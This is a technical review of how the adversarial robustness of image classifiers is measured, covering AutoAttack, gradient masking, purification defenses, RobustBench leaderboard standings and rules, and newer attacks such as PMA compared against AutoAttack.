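Randomness alone doesn't always defeat AutoAttack. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) tested ensembles that use randomly chosen networks. When the individual networks had no unusual gradient masking, AutoAttack was very effective and lowered the ensembles' accuracy to slightly below the networks' average robust accuracy.

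### Optimization and purification at test time

Some defenses do extra work on each image before classifying it. They may "purify" the image to remove a possible attack, or adapt the network's weights or activations to the image. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine of these defenses and found that all nine papers had overestimated their defense's robustness. The defenses took between 2 and 518 times as long as the underlying network to classify an image.

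An attack on the full defense needs a gradient through all of this extra computation. The gradient may vanish or explode, and computing it may take too much time or memory. Some researchers have avoided the problem by running AutoAttack on the underlying network and then testing the resulting images on the full defense.

This is a very weak test, because AutoAttack returns the original image whenever its attacks fail or the network was already wrong. The TRADES network, for example, labels 84.92% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and 53.08% under AutoAttack, so AutoAttack alters only about 32 of every 100 images and returns the other 68 unchanged. It also isn't designed to make the network more confident in a wrong answer, so purification may easily undo the changes it does make.

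Croce, Gowal and colleagues measured the effect on two defenses. One, by Kang and colleagues, adds a layer that solves a differential equation. The other, by Mao and colleagues, adjusts each image in 40 optimization steps.

| Defense | Underlying network | Defense, with images from AutoAttack | Defense, with a better attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, l∞ | 53.9% | 60.9% | 52.2% |
| Kang and colleagues, l2 | 59.1% | 66.8% | 58.2% |
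| Mao and colleagues, l∞ | 59.4% | 67.0% | 58.4% |

For Kang and colleagues' defense, the better attack still computed its altered images on the underlying network, but it ran APGD on every image and kept the altered version even when it hadn't fooled that network. For Mao and colleagues' defense, the attack targeted the full system, using BPDA and averaged gradients. In all three rows, the defense seemed to add at least seven points of robustness but actually removed one or two.

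Mao and colleagues' own results suggested that their AutoAttack figure was too high. They had reported a robust accuracy of 67.79% under AutoAttack but 64.64% under PGD with 50 steps, and an ensemble that uses far more computation than PGD should lower accuracy at least as much.

Diffusion-based purification combines a long computation with randomness. The best-known example, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it over dozens of steps with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) says that DiffPure's designers reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with an estimated gradient, but that later tests showed such figures were too high. Lee and Kim had questioned whether attacks designed for adversarially trained networks were suitable for purification in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based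 Adversarial Purification* (2023).

*ADBM* (2024) re-tested DiffPure using PGD with the full gradient, many steps and heavy averaging. To fit the computation into memory, it recomputed intermediate results instead of storing them. Robust accuracy was 45.83% with one denoising method and 41.21% with another. Small differences in set-up may exist, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of about 25 points or more.

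The old figures are still in use. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* proposes a randomized defense and reports 76.63% under AutoAttack's randomized version. It presents this as a 5.34-point improvement over the 71.29% it uses for DiffPure.

### The models that RobustBench excludes

The RobustBench leaderboard accepts only models that generally have nonzero gradients, always give the same output for the same image, and run no optimization loop during classification. Croce and colleagues argue that uncertified defenses that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the network much more robust.

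These defenses also need attacks that are hard to standardize. When the gradient is zero, the tester must design an approximation of it or use attacks without gradients, which are usually weaker. For randomized models, averaging gradients is often enough, but not always, and robust accuracy has a different meaning when a model's answers vary between runs. Defenses that run an optimization loop at inference usually require a hand-designed loss function.

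The rules could keep out a defense that works. The leaderboard's maintainers accept this bias because they value reliable figures over covering every kind of defense, and they would relax the rules if a reliable standard test became available. The rule against zero gradients probably keeps out few strong defenses, since the maintainers knew of none that relied on zero gradients alone and had competitive robustness. The rule against randomness is harder to justify this way, because randomness can improve robustness and some robustness certificates depend on it.

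### Gradients that exist but mislead

A model can satisfy all three rules and still have gradients that mislead an attack. Large logits and imbalanced gradients caused this problem for cross-entropy in 2020, and targeted DLR revealed the weakness of most of those defenses. But DLR can also fail, as Pintor and colleagues found on a network with an extra class for suspicious inputs. Far from the training data, the network's scores are all nearly equal, so DLR divides by a gap of almost zero and the loss saturates. Robust accuracy was 20% under APGD with DLR and 2% with cross-entropy. On another defense, which detects adversarial inputs, the figures were 68% and 3%. These results are a good reason to keep cross-entropy in the ensemble, even though it rarely adds much on ordinary networks.

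Misleading gradients can also occur in a common architecture. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on machine-read ballots, attacked ResNet-20 networks using the cross-entropy loss and a radius of ε = 255/255. At this radius, the attacker can turn any image into any other, so accuracy should fall to zero. It stayed above zero under APGD, PGD and a version of PGD with momentum, which left one network at 16%.

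The networks in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* are a bigger problem for AutoAttack. Each has a small convolutional network in front of the classifier. They mask gradients to a remarkable degree even though they are fully differentiable. Because they have no rounding or compression step, a tester can't tell from the design which part to replace.

### The warnings and what they miss

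AutoAttack's code looks for several signs of trouble and prints a warning when it finds one. It doesn't adapt the attacks in response.

| Warning | What triggers it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized model | Outputs for the first batch of images change between runs | How badly the randomness disrupts the attacks |
| Zero gradient | The DLR gradient is exactly zero at APGD's starting point | Nonzero gradients that point the wrong way |
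| Optimization loop | The model computes gradients while classifying the first batch | Purification that needs only forward passes |
| Probabilities instead of logits | The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 | Other transformations of the scores |
| Square Attack | It lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the other attacks | Defenses that also obstruct Square Attack |

The check for optimization loops would probably miss Kang and colleagues' defense, because solving a differential equation doesn't require a gradient. It could also miss a defense that uses a diffusion model, which can remove noise using forward passes alone, but the check for randomness would usually catch that defense.

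RobustBench also marks a leaderboard entry as potentially unreliable if the Square Attack warning appears. The warning's 0.2-point threshold is 20 images out of 10,000. Croce and colleagues introduced the warning because of the k-winners-take-all network, on which Square Attack lowered robust accuracy by more than ten points after the other attacks had finished. When they described the warning, that network was the only leaderboard entry with the mark.

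The Square Attack warning can appear even when AutoAttack's figure is nearly right. On the certified MNIST network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.92 points below that of the best gradient-based attack. A difference this large would probably trigger the warning, although the certificate proves that AutoAttack's figure is at most 0.64 points too high. The version of AutoAttack for randomized models doesn't run Square Attack, so the warning never appears for them.

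Pintor and colleagues object that attacks without gradients are too weak and expensive to detect every flawed evaluation. Their own six indicators examine the gradient-based attack directly:

- The gradient is zero or the computer can't calculate it.
- The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, between the image and 100 random points very close to it.
- The attack found an adversarial example but returned a different image.
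- The last ten iterations still produced at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss.
- An image fools a substitute network but not the real one.
- The attack fails even without a limit on the size of the change.

These indicators are more informative than a single warning about Square Attack because each suggests a repair, but they can also raise false alarms. Six published robust models triggered the last indicator, and Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable. One was Carmon and colleagues' network, on which APGD without a size limit failed on three or four of the ten images tried. But an automated search for stronger attacks barely lowered AutoAttack's figure for that network at ε = 8/255. An attack may fail far from the original image and still work well close to it. The indicator is more worrying for a model by Stutz and colleagues, where the unlimited attack failed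 on all ten images and measured robust accuracy at 8/255 was 90%.

Testers can also check whether an attack is too weak without inventing a better one, by running it on a problem with a known answer. They replace the network's last layer and retrain it so that every image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, then run the attack. When Zhang and colleagues tested the attack from the original evaluation of "ensemble everything everywhere" this way, it found an adversarial example only 60% of the time, which was strong evidence that it was too weak.

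### Whether Square Attack rules out gradient masking

The abstract of *Square Attack* says that the attack doesn't rely on local gradients "and thus is not affected by gradient masking". Researchers often extend this claim to the whole ensemble. For example, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) argues that its results are "unlikely to be inflated by obfuscated gradients" because AutoAttack includes Square Attack.

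They are probably right about their own networks. Their method changes adversarial training by leaving the most important pixels of each training image unaltered, and the finished classifier is an ordinary deterministic network. AutoAttack has a good record on such networks. That record is better evidence for their claim than the inclusion of Square Attack, which guarantees much less than they assume.

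Square Attack can reveal a masked gradient without measuring robustness accurately. Pang and colleagues' 2020 network without adversarial training had a robust accuracy of 89.48% under APGD with cross-entropy, 35.82% under Square Attack, and 0% under APGD with the targeted DLR loss. A tester who ran only the first two attacks would have noticed the masking but still overestimated robustness by almost 36 points. If a defense stopped all the gradient-based attacks, AutoAttack's result would be no more accurate than Square Attack's.

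Square Attack also needs informative scores. Alfarra and colleagues' defense adjusts each image to make the network more confident in whatever class it already predicts. This almost never changes the predicted class, so the defense can't add real robustness. But it makes the network highly confident nearly everywhere, which leaves little guidance for an attack that relies on small changes in the score. Alfarra and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 79.2% under a range of attacks. Croce, Gowal and colleagues used RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, and got 66.6% both with and without the defense. Adversarial examples made on the underlying network lowered robust accuracy to 63.7% in both cases.

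Noise in the scores can also stop Square Attack. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Square Attack partly overcame the gradient masking of networks with front ends, but simple ensembles that chose among such networks at random easily defeated it. These ensembles reached AutoAttack accuracies close to the best known.

A network's gradients are not necessarily informative just because gradient-based attacks break more images than Square Attack. In the 2020 re-test, APGD with cross-entropy broke more images than Square Attack on Wang and Zhang's first network, but robust accuracy under APGD was still almost 30 points higher than under the full ensemble. The comparison shows only that following the gradient worked better than a limited random search, and both results can be far from the true value.

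*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reports that its randomized defense had a robust accuracy of 81.81% under Square Attack and 76.63% under AutoAttack's randomized version, which the paper calls the expected order when gradients are informative. But adversarial examples made on a separate ResNet-50 lowered robust accuracy to 70.59%. Like Square Attack, this attack used no gradients from the defense, yet it found more adversarial examples than the attacks that did, which is one of the standard signs of gradient masking. The paper acknowledges that stronger adaptive attacks may lower robust accuracy further.

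## What a leaderboard score under AutoAttack means

Most published AutoAttack figures now appear beside those on RobustBench, the leaderboard that grew out of the results tables in AutoAttack's documentation. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, from September 2026, still describes AutoAttack as its standard tool. The leaderboard gives designers a reason to aim for a high AutoAttack score, so readers need to know how accurate the scores are and whether the test is fair.

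### The rules

Croce and colleagues fix one radius for each dataset and norm, so designers can't pick a radius that suits their defense. Seven CIFAR-10 entries are small exceptions, using 0.031 (about 7.9/255) instead of 8/255.

Designers who want their defense listed must have a public paper and send the maintainers the trained network. The network must meet the restrictions on gradients, randomness and optimization loops. The maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves. They may temporarily list a network they don't have a copy of, but they mark its score as unverified and can remove the entry later.

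The leaderboard ranks networks by a separate column, the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy measured under AutoAttack or any other attack. Anyone can submit a stronger attack. An earlier project, RobustML, relied entirely on such outside tests, but people didn't submit them often enough. Running AutoAttack on every entry guarantees at least one serious test.

On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 l∞ leaderboard, the AutoAttack accuracy and the best known accuracy are the same for 82 of the 98 robust networks. This can mean that stronger attacks failed or nobody submitted one. The best known accuracy column also misses some published results. By 2020, other attacks had broken one more image than AutoAttack on each of two CIFAR-10 networks, one from Mądry and colleagues and one from TRADES, but RobustBench still lists AutoAttack's figures for both.

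The maintainers have promised to adopt any standardized, parameter-free attack that consistently beats AutoAttack on a wide set of models using a similar amount of computation. They give no numerical threshold for "consistently" or "similar".

### The standings in 2026

In April 2026, the newest networks on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard came from papers published in 2024. *VanillaBench* counted the same 98 robust networks in July. The leader is therefore the best of the submitted networks, and a newer defense could be stronger.

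The top-ranked network, which Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) present in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, has a robust accuracy of 73.71%. They trained this WideResNet-94-16 with the TRADES loss and ten PGD steps per image. They used 300 million synthetic images from a diffusion model, 6,000 times the number of real training images in CIFAR-10.

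They first trained many smaller combinations of network and dataset sizes and fitted formulas for how the loss fell, then used these to choose the final sizes. The formulas suggested that the previous record holders had each used too large a network and too little data. Their 79-million-parameter WideResNet-82-8 scored 71.59%, while a 267-million-parameter WideResNet-70-16 from 2023 scored 70.69% with the same training compute.

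The top seven also include Peng and colleagues' RaWideResNet-70-16, which has a modified architecture, and MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one. MeanSparse is an operator added to a network after training.

| Rank | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2 | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
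| 3 | WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| 4 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| 5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% |
| 6 | MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 70.08% | 69.71% |
| 7 | RaWideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse | 93.24% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

Carmon and colleagues' network, which led the 2020 re-test with 59.53%, is now 36th, 14 points behind the leader. Much of the improvement since then depended on additional images, and all of the top ten networks use at least 20 million synthetic ones. Among networks listed with neither extra nor synthetic images, the best score is 58.09%, less than five points above the 53.42% that Rice and colleagues' network scored in 2020. The leaderboard's "extra data" column doesn't count synthetic images, which appear only in a note under the paper's title, so a reader who uses the column to find networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone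 will also get networks trained on synthetic images.

In the ImageNet model tables that Croce and colleagues distribute with their software, MIMIR ranks first with 59.68%, and a network by Liu and colleagues ranks second with 59.56%. MIMIR combines adversarial robustness with masked image modeling, in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of images. Both networks are large Swin transformers, and their scores differ by six images out of 5,000, too few to show which is more robust. The only l∞ ImageNet network in the 2020 re-test scored below 28%.

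The ranking does not take into account accuracy on unaltered images. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.65% on unaltered images, while the best ordinary network reaches 99.5%, according to *VanillaBench*. Many users might prefer MixedNUTS to the leader because it makes about a quarter fewer errors on unaltered images, although its robust accuracy is four points lower.

A high rank also doesn't guarantee that a network handles natural changes in images well. In an example from Croce and colleagues, Carmon and colleagues' network correctly labeled 31.1% of 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary network. Fog is an unusually bad case, and adversarial training helps on average across all the corruption types they test.

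### The disputed record

The network with the MeanSparse operator would rank first on AutoAttack's figures alone, at 75.28%. The operator removes small changes by replacing feature values close to their average with the average. *MeanSparse* (2024) reports new AutoAttack records in four settings, each set by adding the operator to the network that led at the time.

The operator also removes the gradient for the values it replaces. The lower CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 figures on RobustBench come from APGD with a smooth approximation of the gradient (BPDA). In all four settings, the lower figure turns the reported gain into a small loss:

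| Setting | Original network | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, RobustBench's lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞ | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100, l∞ | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, l∞ | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

These figures leave no evidence that the operator helps, though they don't prove that it makes a network less robust, because they are all upper bounds. The automatic warning about unreliable results didn't flag either CIFAR-10 network with MeanSparse. *VanillaBench* still named MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model in July 2026, using the 75.28% figure. Anyone who quotes the leaderboard should use the "best known" column.

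### Tuning to the test

Croce and colleagues invite outside attacks partly because they expected some defenses to become over-adapted to AutoAttack. This can happen even when designers act in good faith. The attacks, their settings and the test images are all public, so a designer can try twenty versions of a defense and publish the one with the highest score. That choice favors real robustness, but also anything that happens to hinder these four attacks. An independent re-run confirms the score but doesn't show how the designer arrived at it.

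Some evidence suggests that early progress did not come only from fitting the test images. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on other datasets with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, including one that repeated CIFAR-10's collection process and one with images from a different source. Networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 generally had higher robust accuracy on these datasets too.

Over-adaptation to the attacks is a more serious concern, and the "best known" column suggests which networks to check for it. The figure in that column is lower than AutoAttack's for 16 CIFAR-10 networks. For 11 of them, the difference is at most 0.13 points and comes from an extra targeted attack that the designers ran themselves. For the other five, the difference is 0.37 to 11.10 points. These are MixedNUTS, the two networks with MeanSparse, Kang and colleagues' network with a differential-equation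 layer, and k-winners-take-all. Kang and colleagues' network would rank fifth by AutoAttack's figure but ranks 16th by the best known one.

All five have an unusual component that changes how the network computes its answer. AutoAttack's figure is probably accurate to within a few tenths of a point for a standard network with adversarial training, but a record that depends on a new component deserves little trust until someone has designed an attack for that component. Wang accepts this for the distance-based defense and warns that a naive test would give "a false sense of security".

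### Are the adversarial examples too easy to detect?

Even an accurate score may not measure robustness to realistic attacks. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 is unrealistically strong because it changes images so much that a simple detector can identify them.

Their detector uses a Fourier transform, which breaks an image into patterns of different frequencies, and passes the strength of each pattern to a standard classifier such as a random forest. One version sees only the image, and another sees the network's internal features. They attacked WideResNet-28-10 networks that had no defense. The table gives the share of images on which an attack fooled the network and also escaped the random-forest detector:

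| Images | What the detector sees | AutoAttack | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner (l2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Image | 0.00% | 53.33% | 42.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | Internal features | 0.33% | 47.00% | 40.67% |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 pixels | Image | 11.00% | 53.00% | 48.33% |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 pixels | Internal features | 0.33% | 52.00% | 51.33% |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | Image | 4.33% | 48.33% | 46.00% |
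| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | Internal features | 0.00% | 52.67% | 58.33% |

All three attacks fooled the undefended networks on every image, so the differences come entirely from the detector. The detector did little better than guessing on DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, which look for the smallest change that fools the network. When Lorenz and colleagues tried smaller radii for AutoAttack, other attacks still did better against the detector. As they raised the resolution to 128 × 128 pixels, AutoAttack and PGD became easier to detect, but DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner did not. They conclude that results on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to the larger images used in practice.

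The detection rates look less impressive when false alarms are included. If the test sets had equal numbers of altered and unaltered images, the published F1 scores (which combine missed attacks and false alarms) imply that the image-only detector flagged about 8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 34% of unaltered 32 × 32 ImageNet images. The version that used internal features raised almost no false alarms on ImageNet.

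The main reply is that robust accuracy measures whether any image within the radius fools the classifier, not whether a detector would notice the change. AutoAttack therefore doesn't need to make a change smaller or less regular than the radius allows. If a system includes a detector, a fair test must attack the classifier and detector together, because both are part of the defense. Lorenz and colleagues trained their detector to recognize these attacks, but the attacks weren't designed to avoid it. Tramèr and colleagues had already broken several detection-based defenses with hand-made attacks, so a high detection rate against an attacker who ignores the detector is weak evidence of safety.

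The comparison with DeepFool also depends on the networks being undefended. A tiny change that is hard to detect may be enough to fool an undefended network. On the l∞-trained CIFAR-10 network in the original FAB experiments, however, DeepFool's successful changes averaged about 8 pixel levels, as large as the leaderboard's radius. Attacks that were hard to detect on undefended networks might therefore be much easier to detect on the robust networks the leaderboard ranks.

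A leaderboard score is a poor guide to practical risk, as Lorenz and colleagues argue. An attacker who must also get past a detector has a harder task than the one AutoAttack tests, and an attacker who can change an image in other ways may have an easier one. Croce and colleagues agree that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in real use.

### How many of the remaining errors are fair?

Perturbations within the radius of 8/255 should not change the true label of any image. If one does, AutoAttack can count a classifier's answer as an error even when a person would give the same answer.

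Bartoldson and colleagues checked the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their leading network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team classified each altered image and later its original, and rated their confidence as high or low. Their accuracy averaged about 64% on the altered images, roughly 25% lower than on the originals. GPT-4's accuracy on the altered images was 44%.

The network misclassified 632 of these images without any attack. AutoAttack normally leaves such images unchanged, so it probably affected people's accuracy on the other images more than the average suggests.

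Bartoldson and colleagues called an altered image valid if at least two of the four participants labeled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had produced a recognizable object of the wrong class, and most participants made the same mistake as the network. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

Of the 2,629 images the leading network got wrong, 1,902 (72%) were still recognizable, so most of its errors were fair. Leaving out the invalid images raises its score from 73.71% to 79.49%. People would average 96.46% on the remaining images and 90.46% on the full set, assuming that they correctly label every image the network got right.

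The 90% figure is not an exact ceiling for the leaderboard. When an altered deer clearly looks like a horse, no classifier can agree with both the original label and the people who see it. This happened on only about 280 images, which would limit a classifier that always agrees with people to about 97%. A network might correctly label some of the ambiguous images from traces that people miss. But AutoAttack was used to fool one network, and a search aimed at people would probably find more images that deceive them. All three people were also on the research team, so the estimates need a larger study.

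The problem probably grows as networks improve. Earlier research cited by Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks on robust networks produce adversarial examples that fool people more easily. A weaker network may fail on a change that no person would notice, so fewer of its errors are unfair. Removing the same 727 images from every network's test would therefore not correct all the scores equally well.

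Bartoldson and colleagues' formulas also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited synthetic data of perfect quality. Human accuracy is also near 90%, which they see as support for a real limit, but the match could be a coincidence because the prediction extends far beyond the networks they trained. They estimate that reaching human accuracy with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as training their leading network took. The computation required will probably limit scores long before human perception does, unless someone finds a much more efficient way to train robust networks.

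## Single attacks reported to beat the ensemble

Several groups report that their own single attack beats AutoAttack or comes very close. Beating AutoAttack can mean measuring a lower robust accuracy on some models, on every model tested, or on average. It can also mean reaching the same accuracy with much less computation.

Within a single run, none of AutoAttack's four component attacks can beat the full ensemble, because AutoAttack counts every image that any of them breaks. Only an outside attack can find images that the run missed. A component can appear to beat the ensemble when the figures come from separate runs. On a CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28-10 by Wang, Pang and colleagues, Al-Najjar and Jelasity measured 67.29% robust accuracy under targeted APGD alone, while Xie and colleagues measured 67.31% under the full ensemble. The difference is two images out of 10,000, which different random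 starts can easily explain.

### The probability margin loss

The Probability Margin Attack (PMA) of Xie and colleagues has the best-documented claim. Its loss resembles the margin loss but uses probabilities instead of logits:

PM loss = p_max − p_y,

where p_y is the probability of the correct class and p_max is the highest probability of any wrong class. The gradient is a weighted sum of two cross-entropy gradients:

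∇(p_max − p_y) = p_y · ∇(−log p_y) + p_max · ∇(log p_max).

The first term is the gradient of untargeted cross-entropy, which lowers the correct class's score. The second is the gradient of targeted cross-entropy, which raises the score of the strongest wrong class. The margin loss adds the same two gradients with equal weights, whereas the weights in the PM loss change as the attack proceeds. While the network still assigns the correct class a probability p_y close to 1, p_max is small and the attack mostly follows untargeted cross-entropy. At the decision boundary the two probabilities are equal, so the contributions of all the other classes cancel and the direction is exactly that of the margin loss.

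If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the PM loss gives the second class about 17 times as much weight as the third. Cross-entropy gives it 7.4 times as much, and the margin loss gives the third class no weight. The attack therefore starts by pushing towards several wrong classes and gradually concentrates on one.

This may be why the loss helps most on datasets with many classes. Xie and colleagues compared losses on 29 leading RobustBench models, and this loss beat the next-best one by 0.03 to 1.56 points. With APGD on ImageNet, it won by an average of 1.22 points.

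The gradient of the PM loss, like that of cross-entropy, vanishes when the logits are very large, as they are in the network of Atzmon and colleagues. Xie and colleagues didn't test PMA on such a network, so their results don't show how well it would work on one.

### Two stages in 100 steps

PMA borrows its procedure from Margin Decomposition, an attack that Ma and colleagues designed for networks with imbalanced gradients. It starts from a random point in the allowed set. For the first 25 of its 100 steps it follows only half of the loss, either raising p_max or lowering p_y. The other 75 steps use the full loss. In each stage the step size is

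α = ε · (1 + cos(πt)),

where t rises from 0 to 1 over the stage. The steps therefore shrink from 2ε almost to zero by step 25, then start again at 2ε for the remaining 75. The first stage in effect searches for a good starting point for the second.

The two halves of the loss are supposed to alternate between restarts, but the main experiments use a single run and therefore only one half. Under the l∞ norm only the gradient's sign matters, so lowering p_y is equivalent to raising cross-entropy, and raising p_max is equivalent to using targeted cross-entropy. The attack that Xie and colleagues tested therefore amounts to 25 steps with a cross-entropy loss and 75 with the PM loss. Al-Najjar and Jelasity's hybrid similarly starts with cross-entropy and continues with DLR.

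Results on two networks show how much the loss and the procedure each contribute:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 by Cui and colleagues | ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L by Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, margin loss | 68.62% | 57.88% |
| PGD, PM loss | 68.47% | 56.50% |
| Two stages, margin loss (Margin Decomposition) | 67.79% | 56.49% |
| Two stages, PM loss (PMA) | 67.72% | 55.94% |

On the CIFAR-10 network, nearly all of the improvement came from the two-stage procedure and its step sizes. On the ImageNet network, the loss and the procedure helped about equally.

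### PMA against AutoAttack

The 29 models were the top ten on RobustBench for CIFAR-10, the top eight for CIFAR-100 and the top eleven for ImageNet at the time. The table gives the difference from AutoAttack's robust accuracy, in percentage points. A negative number means the other attack reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack did.

| Dataset | Models | PMA alone | PMA with targeted APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
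| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.03 to +0.37 | −0.15 to −0.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | +0.06 to +0.31 | −0.09 to −0.02 |
| ImageNet | 11 | +0.08 to +0.34 | −0.09 to −0.03 |

Xie and colleagues write that PMA alone surpasses AutoAttack on three CIFAR-10 models. In their results, PMA wins on two of them by 0.03 points each, or three images out of 10,000, and ties on the third, Peng and colleagues' RaWideResNet-70-16, at 71.10% robust accuracy. The leaderboard's own AutoAttack run on that model gave 71.07%, so PMA would have lost to that run by three images. AutoAttack was stronger on the other 26 models. Over all 29, robust accuracy was on average 0.12 points higher under PMA than under AutoAttack.

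One of the two wins also depends on the number of steps in the first stage. Xie and colleagues tried 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 steps on six of the 29 models and chose 25. With 25 steps, PMA scored 67.72% on Cui and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, and AutoAttack scored 67.75%. With each of the other four settings, PMA scored at least 67.76%, slightly worse than AutoAttack.

PMA's main advantage over AutoAttack is that it needs far less computation. On an ImageNet Swin-B network, it took 718 seconds, about 3% of AutoAttack's 22,328. It needs about 200 queries per image, while AutoAttack needs nearly 7,000 on a model with 70% robust accuracy.

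This makes some tests possible that AutoAttack would take too long to run. Xie and colleagues collected a million captioned web images and attacked five ImageNet models on all of them, which they estimated would take months with AutoAttack. The images had no class labels, so they measured how often a model's prediction stayed the same under attack. This share fell from above 59% on the ImageNet test set to below 19% on the web images. They also ran AutoAttack on a random sample of 10,000 images, where PMA's figures were 0.10 to 0.76 points higher than AutoAttack's, so a gap of 0.12 points can't be assumed for unfamiliar images.

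### Adding targeted APGD

Xie and colleagues also paired PMA with each of 16 other attacks on the ten CIFAR-10 models, and targeted APGD worked best. This pair, which they call PMA+, beat AutoAttack on all 29 models by an average of 0.06 points and took about a quarter of the time.

Since AutoAttack already contains targeted APGD, the pair's advantage must come from PMA, which breaks more of the remaining images than untargeted APGD, FAB and Square Attack do together. The *MixedNUTS* (2024) paper, which combines robust and ordinary classifiers, supports this by reporting that, on its base classifiers, FAB and Square Attack rarely succeeded on images that both APGD attacks had failed to break.

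PMA+ beat AutoAttack in all 29 comparisons, which would be unlikely if the two were equally strong. A margin of 0.02 points on one model could disappear with a different random seed, but the consistent results suggest that PMA+ is a slightly stronger test for this kind of model. It also takes less compute.

### MultiTargeted and Margin Decomposition

Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack (2019), which predates AutoAttack, runs PGD once for each wrong class t to raise the logit difference z_t − z_y. Ma and colleagues compared it with AutoAttack and two versions of their Margin Decomposition attack on 17 CIFAR-10 models. The untargeted version of Margin Decomposition splits the margin loss into its two logits for the first 20 of 100 steps, and the multi-targeted version repeats this for each class.

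Four of the 17 defenses were those with highly imbalanced gradients by Zhang and Wang, Zhang and Xu, Wang and Zhang, and Kim and Wang. The table again gives the difference from AutoAttack's figure, in points:

| Attack | Steps per image | The four imbalanced models | The other 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiTargeted | 1,000 | +6.72 to +29.84 | +0.06 to +1.23 |
| Margin Decomposition | 100 | +2.78 to +8.61 | +0.14 to +2.33 |
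| Multi-targeted Margin Decomposition | 1,000 | +0.07 to +1.08 | −0.06 to +0.08 |

Only the multi-targeted version of Margin Decomposition beat AutoAttack. It won on seven models, by 0.01 to 0.06 points, with about a fifth of the queries that AutoAttack uses on an image that survives. It lost on the other ten, including all four with imbalanced gradients, the problem Ma and colleagues designed the method to address.

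MultiTargeted did almost as well as AutoAttack on ordinary robust networks, but it reduced the robust accuracy of Zhang and Xu's defense only to 66.30%, compared with 36.46% for AutoAttack.

### Attacks that use hidden layers or a second network

*LAFEAT* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2021) attacks a network through its hidden layers. The tester trains extra classifiers on the outputs of these layers, then uses them to guide the gradient steps. In a preliminary experiment on seven defenses, including those of Zhang and Wang and of Zhang and Xu, images designed to disrupt one early layer often fooled the whole network when ordinary PGD had not.

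LAFEAT's designers call it the strongest attack of its time against a wide variety of defenses. They report that it matched the leading entry on the public list for the heavily tested TRADES network on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack had come within one image of the 2020 record on that list. LAFEAT also requires the tester to train new classifiers for every network.

The guided attack in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, called G-PGA, uses a second network whose gradients are not masked. Its loss pushes the target network's logits away from those it gave for the original image and towards those of the second network. It also rescales the logits before computing cross-entropy. The results below are for networks without label smoothing:

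| Dataset and training method | AutoAttack | G-PGA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 44.0% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 53.1% | 52.8% |
| CIFAR-100, Mądry and colleagues | 24.0% | 23.0% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 25.1% | 25.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers), Mądry and colleagues | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| SVHN, TRADES | 56.8% | 55.0% |

G-PGA beat AutoAttack on two of three ImageNet networks, by 0.9 and 0.2 points, and tied on the third. The networks were trained and tested at different radii. G-PGA took between 2% and 13% of AutoAttack's running time, depending on the dataset.

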